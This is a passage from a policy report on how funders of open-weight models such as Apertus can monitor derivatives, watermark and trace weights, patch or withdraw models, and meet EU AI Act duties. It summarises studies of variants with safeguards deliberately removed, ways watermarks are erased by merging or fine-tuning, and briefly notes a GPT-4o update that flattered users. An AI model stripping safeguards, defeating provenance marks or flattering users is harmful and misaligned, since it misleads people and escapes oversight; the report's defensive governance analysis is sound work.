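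A server that fetches Apertus every night adds 365 downloads a year, while an IT department may download it once for thousands of staff. The count on the original model's page also leaves out downloads of models derived from it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. Download figures can still show a sudden jump in interest, which is a reason for the funder to look more closely.

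Operators of hosted services could report how many accounts they closed for fraud without handing over anyone's prompts. A funder can also learn from other companies' services. If the operator of a closed model of similar ability uncovers a new kind of scam, the funder should assume people can run the same scam with the model it funded.

### What published variants reveal

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examines language models whose makers had deliberately removed their safeguards. It found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so a funder could find many of them by watching a few accounts. The originals were much more scattered, and 61% of their makers had published only one.

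Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool appeared that automated much of the work. After that, they published about 338 a month. A funder that saw variants of its own model multiply that winter could easily have blamed the model for an increase that the tool caused.

The company also found 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, and judged that the rest could serve good or bad purposes. A single family of models accounted for 30% of the projects, mainly because it was easy to install. The number of variants is therefore a poor guide to which models people build on.

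These figures are rough. 10a Labs searched mostly by keyword, which favours makers who advertise what they have done, and a language model sorted the results without a human check. The study left out private collections and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope. Most of the models descended from Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen. Only 1% came from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, a group that would include the state-funded Falcon.

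A funder searching for variants of its model has to follow several generations of descendants. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the parent models that developers had named. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, and a search that stopped at the first generation would have found only 18 of them.

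Information also gets lost as models are adapted. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's documentation was about half as long as its parent's on average. In 15% of cases the licence changed, usually to a less restrictive one, so someone who downloads a model two steps removed from Apertus may never see the Swiss usage policy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. A funder needs technical tests to find derivatives of its own model among them.

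### Marks built into the weights

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that a program can detect but readers don't notice. A company that hosts a model can add the pattern as the model writes. Someone running an open-weight model could switch that step off, so its developer has to build the pattern into the weights.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, do this by changing the last layer of the model, which gives each possible next token a score. They draw up several secret lists of tokens and alter the layer so that it raises the scores of the tokens on one list. The meaning of the preceding text determines which list, so a paraphrase tends to call up the same one. The model still writes fluently, but it picks the listed tokens a little more often than it otherwise would. To check a passage, the developer calculates

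score = (1/T) × Σ log(p₁ / p₀)

where T is the number of tokens in the passage, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the marked and unmarked models give each token. If every token is 10% more likely under the marked model, the score is about 0.095. The developer then picks a threshold that only a small share of unmarked text exceeds, such as 1%.

At that threshold, Bakshi and colleagues detected more than 99% of marked passages of 200 tokens. After a different model paraphrased the passages, they still detected 91% of those from one model and 79% of those from a second. Changes to the weights can do more damage, as two other studies also found. *MarkTune* (2025) tested a different mark against compression, pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging (combining the weights of two or more models). *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen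 and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a mark remained after fine-tuning in a specialised subject.

| Study | Change to the model | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshi and colleagues | Compression | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 99% | 100% of news text, 70% of answers to instructions |
| *MarkTune* | Compression | 96% | 75% |
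| *MarkTune* | Pruning | 96% | 84% |
| *MarkTune* | Merging | 96% | 58% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuning in a specialised subject | About 98% | 15–25% in that subject, 28–40% elsewhere |

The studies used different models and marks, so small differences between rows mean little. Casper and colleagues also report that common modifications can make current marks undetectable. Most people who make such changes destroy the mark by accident. Scharff and colleagues at ETH Zurich, one of the institutes behind Apertus, had some success by simulating a merge at each step while they trained the mark into the model. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points with one common merging method.

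The *OpenStamp* method also requires the developer to keep the unmarked weights private, because anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and recover the mark. It therefore doesn't work for a model that is already public. It is also harder to use in fully open projects like Apertus, because the checkpoints they publish from earlier in training might reveal the mark.

Even when the mark is intact, a detector can produce many false alarms. Suppose the police check 100,000 scam emails, of which 100 came from the marked model. A detector that catches 99% of marked text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 of the marked emails and 999 others. An investigator could use a flag as a lead, but it would be poor evidence against anyone.

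### Testing whether one model descends from another

A funder that suspects a scam website runs on a modified copy of its model can test this if the site answers prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent, and counts how often they produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect with several unrelated models in the same way. If, over enough prompts, the suspect agrees with its supposed parent 45% of the time and with the closest unrelated model only 30% of the time, it is probably a descendant.

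On more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the descendants, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the smaller Apertus model. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin, but a criminal might.

Tests of whether two models are related are more reliable when the suspect model's weights are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the weights of 21 models that shared Llama 2's design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens.

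*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that suits fully open models particularly well. A model memorizes examples from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones, and models derived from it inherit this tendency. The tester checks whether the suspect model predicts the later examples better. If the developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model should show this pattern only by chance, so the tester can calculate the exact probability of a false alarm. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and Olmo models, that probability was about one in 100 million or less.

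This test requires only a record of the order of the training data, with no change to the model and no secrets. A funder should require every developer to keep that record because it is very easy to save and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Kuditipudi and colleagues can also trace a few hundred tokens of text without access to the suspect model, but they have to repeat the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order. If the larger Apertus model took half of CSCS's 10 million GPU hours, repeating the last 1% once would take 50,000 GPU hours, or about $150,000 at $3 an hour, an expense few crimes would justify.

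### Searching a whole platform

Casper and colleagues consider a complete family tree of the models on a platform like Hugging Face impractical with current methods, because it would take millions of comparisons between models and thousands of new ones may be uploaded each day. A funder has an easier task because it only needs to find descendants of its own few models.

The modelDNA tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model file of about 15 gigabytes and compares this sample with samples from known models. In a test on 15 models with well-documented origins, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches. The test was small, and the tool can't recognise a model trained on another model's output. Bin Adil and Aamir designed it to give no result when the evidence is weak, because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

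Each scan takes about two minutes. At that rate, one laptop would need 11 years to check all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, and a hundred laptops would need 40 days. But a model's file begins with a short description of its structure, so the funder could read that first and scan only models with the same structure as its own. This would miss some merged models whose makers had changed the number of layers.

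Another tool could then help identify which descendants to examine. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scan that checks a model for altered safety training in 10 to 40 seconds. The scan was tested on 14 models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the larger Apertus model is well outside the tested range.

Tools for tracing image generators are less developed, although the evidence of harm is strongest for these models. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 image models and found only a moderate correlation (0.46) between their measured similarity and their known family tree. A government that funded an image generator would have to rely more on model names and descriptions, as Hawkins and colleagues did when they counted deepfake models.

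### A monitoring duty in the grant

Developers of open-weight models appear from their reports to do little monitoring after release. None of the ten leading developers that Casper and colleagues reviewed mentioned any means of tracing its models. Hosting platforms do more. *Beyond the Binary* reports that a security scanner on Hugging Face has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models. But the scanner looks for threats such as hidden backdoors, so a model that gives clear advice on fraud could pass. The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor and emphasises precautions before release instead.

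A funder could also ask, in the grant agreement, that the university or company name a contact who has to answer reports within a fixed time, such as five working days. The duty should belong to the institution, since researchers change jobs.

The public also needs somewhere to report problems. The Apertus team already has a public repository for this, but someone who gets weapons advice from a model should be able to report it privately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that developers and downstream users be able to report incidents, much as people report medical complications and faulty equipment. If funders agreed on a common form, perhaps based on the template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), they could compare incidents across models.

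The developer should search for harmful variants every month for at least a year. The ten largest model families that Laufer and colleagues studied grew slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off, so the search should not be concentrated in the first few weeks. The developer should also repeat the tampering evaluation once a year, and sooner if somebody finds a much better way to bring out hidden abilities. The funder should keep the original questions and scores for comparison.

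A public report every six months would suit a project like Apertus, which plans new versions about that often. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they disclose, has seven indicators for monitoring after release that could serve as the report's headings. They include how people can report misuse and whether outside researchers can test the model without fear of legal action.

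All this has to continue after the grant ends. At $20,000 a month for a specialist, a quarter of one person's time costs $60,000 a year. With $10,000 for computing and $100,000 for retesting a model like Apertus, the total is $170,000 a year, or $510,000 over three years. That is less than 0.7% of the NSF's award to Ai2. The funder should set the money aside at the start, particularly if its main contribution is supercomputer time, which can't be used to pay salaries.

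### Privacy, small teams and unread reports

Monitoring could become surveillance if a funder made the software report back or required operators to hand over prompts. Ticino chose Apertus partly to keep its documents private, and a reporting feature would defeat that purpose. It would also catch few criminals, because they could turn it off. The duty to monitor should therefore cover only public material, voluntary reports and totals from hosted services.

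Every copy of the model carries the same watermark, so the watermark cannot identify the user. But an employer who has a worker's letter could use the detector to find out whether the worker wrote it with the model. The developer should therefore limit who can use the detector and record each search.

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that monitoring can be costly for small companies and that compulsory disclosure can expose confidential information. A university team would have similar trouble, since it may have no lawyer and nobody trained to handle reports of child abuse. European funders could give the searches and the sensitive cases to one shared office, perhaps the one that tests their models before release. A team that publishes a small reference model may need only a contact and a reporting channel.

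A funder cannot recall copies of a model it has released, which makes it harder to answer the objection that nobody will act on the reports. The funder can still change its next release, warn the people at risk and ask platforms or hosting companies to act. The grant agreement should specify in advance which findings require a response, because officials will be tempted to explain away bad news about a model they have promoted.

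| Finding | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A variant without safeguards, no more capable than the tampering evaluation predicted | Record it | Next report |
| A variant made for abuse or openly sold for crime | Tell the platform and, where the law may have been broken, the police or a hotline | 24 hours |
| Several credible reports of the same fault in ordinary use | Investigate, warn users and plan a correction | Two weeks |
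| A retest that shows a serious new hazardous ability | Tell the funder and an outside evaluator; suspend the next release until they have checked the result | 24 hours |
| A likely link between the model and a serious crime | Give investigators the evidence and its error rate; accuse nobody in public | 24 hours |

A funder that publishes weights should expect somebody to remove the safeguards, and it should already have accepted that risk when it approved the release. If every such variant raised an alarm, the person receiving the alarms would soon stop reading them. A variant that does something the tampering evaluation missed is much more important, because the funder may have approved the release on a mistaken estimate of the danger.

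## Whether a released model can be recalled or patched

In April 2025, OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). It restored the earlier version first, then tested new fixes (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and users did not have to do anything.

OpenAI cannot recall or patch copies of its open-weight gpt-oss models that people have already downloaded. It could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but a developer cannot put safeguards back into a model it no longer controls, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*.

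A government that pays for an open-weight model cannot recall every copy. It can make the model harder to find, more expensive to run or less attractive than a newer version, but these measures affect some users much more than others.

### Licences and revocation

Apertus's licence, Apache 2.0, gives each recipient a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license" to copy, change and distribute the model. People who pass the model on must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark any files they changed, all of which a fraudster can do. ETH Zurich and EPFL could publish the next version on stricter terms, but they cannot withdraw permission for the current one from anyone who complies.

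Apertus also has an acceptable use policy, which adds requirements to those of its Apache 2.0 license. After EPFL and its partners released the first version, a participant on the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed out that someone who accepts the policy and then redistributes the unmodified model under Apache 2.0 may be breaking a promise to the developers, but the next recipient has to comply only with that license.

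Copies of Apertus already differ in whether they require users to accept the terms. The uploader of *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated* removed that step, calling it "privacy-violating", though the policy text is still on the page. The maker of a text-only version, Hugging Face's *Apertus 1.5 8B*, kept it.

A licence can instead grant permission on the condition that the model isn't used in certain ways. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, has such a licence. The research collaboration BigScience trained it on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022, making it an early example of a publicly funded open-weight model. The licence forbids exploiting children, spreading falsehoods to harm people and giving medical advice, among other uses. Anyone who distributes a modified version must pass on the restrictions.

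No lawsuit over BLOOM's restrictions appears to be on public record in the four years since its release. This is probably because nobody was in a position to notice violations or to sue, though it may be that few people have broken the restrictions. A lawsuit needs an identifiable defendant, a court with jurisdiction over them and a claimant with money. BigScience was probably poorly placed to bring one, because it was a temporary collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. Many countries have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a human author. If it does not, a person who never agreed to the licence may not need its permission.

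Licence restrictions still affect companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. A funder could go further and reserve the right to revoke the licence if a serious hazard were discovered, which is about as close to a recall as the law could get. Swisscom would then have to stop offering the model.

But a revocable licence would undermine much of what the funder wanted from open weights. A hospital could lose a model it had spent a year adapting, and a foreign ministry that chose Apertus to escape an American supplier's control would be under Swiss control instead. According to Lawfare, the American order against Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026 caused a loss of trust that continued after the order was reversed. A funder that wants the power to revoke a licence should probably limit it to hazards that an outside evaluator has confirmed, and promise a replacement version before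 the permission ends.

### Taking down the download page

In 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 of the image generator from Hugging Face. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes this version as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse images, and raises the possibility that models like it had been trained on photographs of real abuse.

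Someone had already asked Hugging Face in 2022 to take the model down, in a dispute over who owned it. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* discussion shows that the company marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request before doing more. The page stayed up for almost two more years.

When Runway finally deleted the model from Hugging Face, it hardly became less available. By 7 September 2024 a community account there was offering a copy. In April 2025 Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads of that copy over roughly the previous month, and in November 2025, more than a year after the takedown, it showed 2.36 million. Many of these downloads will have come from automated programs, but those programs are still a form of use.

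The deletion inconvenienced honest users. In a forum thread called *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who wanted to train the model further could not open the page and asked the site to restore their access. Another user directed them to the copy in a reply that anyone with bad intentions could also have read.

A platform can automatically block identical copies of a banned file. It calculates the file's hash, a short code that is always the same for the same file, and rejects any upload with the same hash. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the platform would also need the slower tests that recognise models derived from the original.

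The developer may also have no legal right to demand removal. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to redistribute Apertus, so ETH Zurich could not use a copyright claim against someone who re-uploaded the model under the licence's terms. It would have to rely on the platform's own rules or a court order on other grounds. Before release, a funder should ask the main platforms what evidence they would want before removing a model.

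Warning people about a takedown gives them time to save copies. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that imitate real people and gave their makers short notice before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

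Even so, the ban may have had some effect. Civitai listed more than 34,000 celebrity models at the end of 2024, and the number rescued was about a seventh of that, though people may have saved others elsewhere. Takedowns probably work best against large numbers of obscure models that few people will bother to copy, and less well against a government's flagship model with millions of downloads.

### Apertus's output filter

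A patch corrects a model without withdrawing it. The Apertus team planned one for people who want their personal data removed. In the first version's usage policy, EPFL and ETH Zurich promised to regularly provide a file of hashes based on the deletion requests they received. They strongly advised users to download the file every six months and apply it to the model's output.

Suppose that Apertus sometimes reveals Anna Keller's phone number, and she asks the developers to delete it. With a simple filter of this kind, they would calculate the number's hash and add it to the file. A company running Apertus would download the file, and its software would calculate the hash of every phone number in the model's output and blank out any match before the user sees it. Because the file contains only hashes, the developers would not have to publish a list of the details people wanted to hide.

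Hashes protect phone numbers rather poorly, however. Switzerland has about 50 million possible mobile numbers, so a laptop that calculates a million hashes a second could try them all in under a minute, and anyone could find out which numbers were in the file. The developers could slow this down by using a slower hash, but that would slow the filter too. The filter could also easily miss a match, because adding the country code to a number changes its hash unless the software first puts every number into the same format.

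The larger weakness is that the filter works only if the person running the model chooses to use it. The developers have to publish the file, and the user has to hear about it, install it and keep it up to date. Swisscom might do all this for its customers, but a stalker looking for Anna Keller, the person she has most reason to fear, would leave the filter off.

The output filter does not seem to have been released. The Swiss AI Initiative's download page, *Apertus 70B 2509*, still did not include one in July 2026, ten months after the model's release. The developers may have received few requests that required a filter. For version 1.5, Swiss AI relies on updated data filters and new weights instead.

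The advantage of new weights over a filter is that users cannot switch off the correction without going back to an older version. But new weights take longer to reach users. A request may wait six months for the next version, and a user who follows the advice to update every six months may take another six to install it. Even a careful user might therefore wait a year for the correction Anna Keller requested, whereas a hash file could be ready the next day.

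The correction may also be incomplete, because the team made Apertus 1.5 by training the original models further instead of starting again. The larger model was trained on 15 trillion tokens before the new filters and 2 trillion after, so about 88% of its training preceded them. Removing a document from the later data does not remove what the model learned from it earlier. The measures against memorisation in the first version should make exact repetition rare, but they were not designed to remove one person's details on request.

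### Replacement versions

The cost of a better version depends on what is wrong with the old one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so

GPU hours = 6 × N × T / (3,600 × R)

where N is the number of weights, T the number of training tokens and R the number of operations a chip completes each second. The table applies this to a model with 70 billion weights, assuming 400 trillion operations a second and a price of $3 per GPU hour. It leaves out staff and safety tests.

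| Correction | Training text (tokens) | GPU hours | Computing cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the finished model on 3.7 million examples | 3.7 billion | 1,100 | $3,000 | Flattery, careless advice, weak refusals |
| Train it further, as for Apertus 1.5 | 2 trillion | 580,000 | $1.8 million | Missing or outdated knowledge |
| Train it again from the start | 15 trillion | 4.4 million | $13 million | Text the model should never have learned from |

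A project that still had its staff could correct a fault like GPT-4o's flattery within weeks and at little cost. No funder would pay $13 million to retrain a model just to remove one person's phone number, but it might have to if the model turned out to have learned from a large collection of hazardous or illegal material.

The project may also have to correct several models at once. CSCS reports that the Swiss team recently introduced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for smaller machines. The team made them by training small models to imitate larger ones and by storing weights at lower precision. Correcting the main model does not correct a compact model or a version built by outsiders until its makers rebuild it.

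Users then have to switch to the new version, and there is little good evidence on how quickly they do. Downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that some never will. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive copy on Hugging Face, describes the model as several major generations out of date. Yet three years after release, the model's main copy had more than 2 million monthly downloads, even though the model's licence asked users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

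Like a laboratory repeating an experiment, a hospital can have a good reason to keep an old model. If it has adapted and tested one version, it would have to do both again for a new one. The software needed to run the new version may also not be ready. When Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, users needed the team's own modified copies of two standard programs to run it. In September the team announced that getting started had become easier, according to the website of EPFL and its partners.

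Apertus users also receive conflicting guidance about updating. The organisers' Hugging Face page for Hack Apertus, a series of programming contests running from October 2026 to May 2027, lists the smaller model from September 2025 alongside version 1.5 among the models to use. Anyone who enters with the old model will be building on weights that, according to the developers' own advice, users should have stopped using months earlier.

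A hosting service can move its users to a new model much faster. CSCS retired the original Apertus models about three months after version 1.5 appeared, and its users had to switch whether or not they had read a notice. A host can replace an open-weight model for its own users nearly as easily as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

The Apertus team can also email people who downloaded version 1.5 from its page, because they had to share an address. Email would be a good way to warn hospitals about a dangerous fault, if the privacy policy allows it. It would not reach people who got a copy without sharing an address, and a developer that collects no addresses before release cannot ask for them afterwards.

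The kind of fault matters more than any of these arrangements. A hospital whose model gives patients the wrong dose of a medicine will want the correction, but a criminal will want to keep a version that is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software. He would also learn from a public warning which version to download. A funder should therefore widely announce faults that users will want corrected, but tell platforms, hosting companies and possible victims about a hazardous ability before it tells the public.

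### What a funder can recover

If a funder wants its money back, most of it will already have been spent. The funder can usually withhold only the computing time or grant instalments it has not yet provided.

The general rules for US federal grants let an agency withhold payments, disallow costs, end the award and refuse future awards if a recipient breaks the terms. The agency can punish a university that skipped a required test, but it has a weaker case against one that passed every test and later discovered a fault.

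The funder should recover grant money from a team that concealed a result or ignored a release condition, but should pay for the correction when a team reports a problem promptly. If a developer had to repay its grant whenever somebody found a hazard, it would have a strong reason not to look for hazards.

The same American rules usually give the government a permanent right to reproduce, publish and use grant-funded work for federal purposes. If the developer had closed down, that right would let an agency that had the weights and training records publish a corrected version. The right does not let the agency stop others from using the original. A funder that wants a say over later versions, the project's name or the official download page has to write that into the funding agreement.

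Withdrawing a project's funding does not affect copies of the model that people have already downloaded. It may make matters worse, because the researchers who would have written the patch may be the first to lose their jobs.

### Export controls

Governments have powers that funders lack, most prominently export controls. The June order against Anthropic concerned hosted models, and published weights are harder to restrict. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at "the right chokepoints".

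American rules have so far not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but excluded open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The department does not currently enforce this rule. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the practical reason for excluding open-weight models is that nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of weights after publication.

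The US and Chinese governments have both since signalled that they want more control. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the United States to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts trade with organisations the government considers a security risk. Such a listing targets foreign suppliers, so it is of no use to a government that wants to control a model it paid for itself.

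Export controls also do little about misuse at home. Much of the American debate has concerned Chinese misuse of American models, as Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes, but an export rule would not apply to a fraudster in Ohio who downloads one. For a government that funds its own model, the most useful time to intervene is before publication, when the weights are still on a few machines and the government can withhold them.

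### Duties on cloud and hosting companies

After publication, a government can still regulate the companies that help people find and run a model. MacCarthy's proposed ban would work this way, though he accepts that it could not easily reach offshore data centres. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A government could write a similar rule for any model that failed a safety test, including its own models.

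How much a duty on cloud companies achieves depends on the size of the model. The smaller Apertus runs on a personal computer, so the duty would not prevent someone from using it for even a large campaign of fraudulent email. If that computer generates 2,000 tokens a second by working on many messages at once, it can produce a million 200-token emails in about 28 hours.

A model with a trillion parameters, like Genesis-Science-1, needs about thirteen expensive chips to run. Few criminals will buy them, but somebody could rent all thirteen for eight hours for $312, at $3 an hour each. The cloud company could refuse only if it knew what the customer was running.

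A cloud company will often know that it is hosting a banned model if it offers the model as a ready-made service, because it chose the model and installed the weights. It can remove the model from its catalogue in a day. A customer who rents an empty machine and copies in the weights is much harder to supervise. The company would have to inspect private files, which a hospital or a ministry would find unacceptable, and comparing hashes would miss any modified copy. A government could reasonably require companies to withdraw a hazardous model from their catalogues and to act on specific evidence about a customer, without requiring them to search every machine.

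Rules on who may rent computing power have advanced slowly. American proposals to make cloud companies report some foreign customers' AI training never took effect. In early 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips. Such limits would mostly slow the training and large-scale use of big models abroad. They could not target a particular dangerous open-weight model unless the cloud company could recognise it.

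MacCarthy proposes addressing the offshore problem through cooperation, above all with China. He notes that the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and thinks they could do the same for narrow, technical dangers from AI. If they agreed to remove a particular model from their clouds and platforms, a criminal would have far fewer places to run it, though either government could still keep a copy.

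### Which measures reach whom

The table compares the measures by the people they affect. Careless users here are people who mean no harm but do not read notices or install updates.

| Measure | Honest users | Careless users | Criminals | Foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter or revocable licence | Comply | Often unaware of it | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Takedown | Lose their usual source | Keep the copy they have | Find another copy | Keep the copy they have |
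| Output filter | Install it | Seldom install it | Leave it off | Leave it off |
| Replacement version | Switch when their work allows | Switch only if a hosting service does it for them | Keep whichever version is more useful | Keep both |
| Withheld funding | May lose future updates | May lose future updates | No effect | No effect |
| Export controls on later versions | Foreign users may lose updates | Foreign users may lose updates | Little effect | Some delay |
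| Duties on cloud and hosting companies | Lose or change the hosted model | Lose or change the hosted model | More trouble with large models, little with small ones | Use their own data centres |

Careless users may be the largest group, and a funder can protect many of them by encouraging reliable hosting services. A small town that uses Apertus through Swisscom receives a correction when Swisscom installs it. If the town runs its own copy, it may still be using the faulty version years later. Privacy is a good reason to run its own copy, but the town then needs someone responsible for updates.

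The funder has to make its most important choices about guarding against criminals and foreign states before anyone downloads the weights. Before then, it can decide to offer the model only as a hosted service, or to leave hazardous material out of the training data. A hardware lock, if one became practical, would also have to be in place by then. The developer cannot add these protections to copies that people already have.

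Some preparations for ordinary faults must also be made early. The developer cannot add a right to revoke after publishing under an irrevocable licence. It has to ask for a contact address on the download page from the first day and save the training records while it still has them. The funder should reserve computing time and salaries for at least one corrected version, since a team whose grant has ended may be unable to afford even a $3,000 correction.

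The funder must also decide whether it could accept people using the model indefinitely in its worst known form, with the safeguards removed and no updates installed. If the tampering evaluation suggests that the funder could not accept this, a promise to patch the model later does not justify publishing it.

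## What the law requires before release and who is liable for harm

The law may require a developer to document, test or report on a model before publishing its weights, and courts decide who has to pay if the model injures someone. Most publicly funded models released so far are too small to trigger the heaviest requirements. A person injured by one would have a fair chance of getting compensation from a business that used it carelessly, but a poor chance of getting it from the government that funded the model.

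### European rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places its duties for models on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. A ministry that commissions a model and publishes it as its own would be the provider, but one that only gives a university a grant would not. In a consortium, according to the law firm Freshfields, the provider is typically the coordinator and sometimes the consortium itself. For EUROPA that probably means Domyn, and the partners should agree on who the provider is before they publish.

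Under European Commission guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also write technical documentation for regulators and tell businesses that build on the model what they need to know about it.

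A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for businesses, but it must still provide the summary and have the copyright policy. It can lose this exemption if it makes money from the model. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the guidelines count a paid licence for commercial users as making money. They also count collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is used only for security and brings no commercial gain. The Apertus download page collects email addresses. The Swiss team should keep the exemption if it uses them only to warn people about dangerous faults, but it could lose the exemption if it uses them to advertise paid courses.

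These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a month before the first Apertus release. The Act exempts models that exist only for scientific research, but Apertus hardly qualifies, since any company may build a product on it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, which delay the rules for many high-risk AI systems until 2027 and 2028, add new prohibited categories and give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The delay helps a hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on Apertus more than it helps the Apertus team. After negotiators agreed on the amendments, the reference site Your AI Reference noted that the core duties for general-purpose models would stay the same. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been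 able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Apertus and the compute threshold

The open-source exemptions don't apply to a model that poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The provider must notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The provider must also evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act doesn't specify whether adversarial testing includes a tampering evaluation.

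At six operations per weight for each token, training the first version of the larger Apertus model took about

6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

EPFL and its partners reported 6.74 × 10^24, which is 7% more than this estimate and about two thirds of the threshold. But the Act counts all the training that went into a model, so the total for version 1.5 includes the first version's training.

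| Apertus 70B | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First version, as reported | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
| Version 1.5, after 2 trillion more tokens | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% |
| After three more updates of that size | 10.1 × 10^24 | 101% |

With two updates a year, Apertus could cross the threshold around the start of 2028. Its developers would then have the same safety duties as those of a leading commercial model, even if Apertus were still less capable than other open models in every hazardous field. They could avoid this by training a new model from scratch, but that would cost far more than a safety evaluation.

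EUROPA may be the first to pass the training-compute threshold. A model with 400 billion weights would pass it after training on about 4 trillion tokens if it used every weight for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If EUROPA used a tenth, it could train on about 42 trillion tokens before passing the threshold.

Compute is a rough measure of danger. A small model trained on unusual pathogen data could be more hazardous than a large one that translates contracts. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its abilities, but somebody has to notice the model first.

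Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. For the first Apertus 70B, that means 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or further training on more than 5 trillion tokens. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, that training would cost about $4.7 million. Fine-tuning Apertus on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold compute.

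This high threshold protects the many hospitals and students who adapt models for good reasons, but it also means the Act's duties for models rarely apply to people who remove the safeguards. They may still break criminal law or the Act's separate rules on how people use AI.

### The voluntary American review

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary review instead. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of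 new models and creates no right to sue the government.

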